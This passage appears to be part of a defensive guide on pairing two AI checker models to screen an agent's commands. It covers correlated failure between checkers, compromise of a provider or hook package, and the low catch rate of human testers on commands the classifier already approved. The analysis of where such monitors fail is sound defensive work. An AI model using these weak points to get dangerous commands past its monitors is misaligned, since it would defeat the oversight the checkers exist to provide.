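A developer choosing two models as checkers can look for a pair whose answers share little structure. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared structure by compressing the answers of 38 models in pairs. Correlated failure, corrected for chance, was 48% lower among the pairs whose answers differed most than among those whose answers differed least. The overall association was modest, so this measure can help narrow the choice but can't replace testing the two checkers.

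Checker models from two providers can protect against a compromise of one provider even if the models make similar mistakes. An intruder at one provider cannot change the other's answers, so a malicious command gets past both checkers only if the intact one misses it by itself. This protection is lost if both verdicts pass through the same client library, relay or hook package. Two separate hook packages would each need their own account or sandbox, so that a hostile one cannot reach the other's files.

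A second checker can also be compromised. If each checker has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1.99%, and an attacker needs only one to steal credentials. In the invented example with limited permissions, the harmful actions that the first checker misses cause an average loss of 1,000 a year. A second checker with the same limited permissions adds an expected loss of about 500 a year from compromise, so it has to catch roughly half of what the first one misses to be worthwhile.

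That standard is hard to meet if the two share many errors. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. A person who sees only what the classifier has approved may therefore add less protection than their overall catch rate suggests.

Testing each checker separately can't show whether both miss the same commands. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining separate test results made a stack of safeguards look safer than it was when they tested the whole stack. A developer can instead give both checkers the same known dangerous commands and count how many get past both. Two checkers that each miss 1% of such commands would both miss an average of 0.1 in 1,000 if their misses were independent, but between five and six if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.
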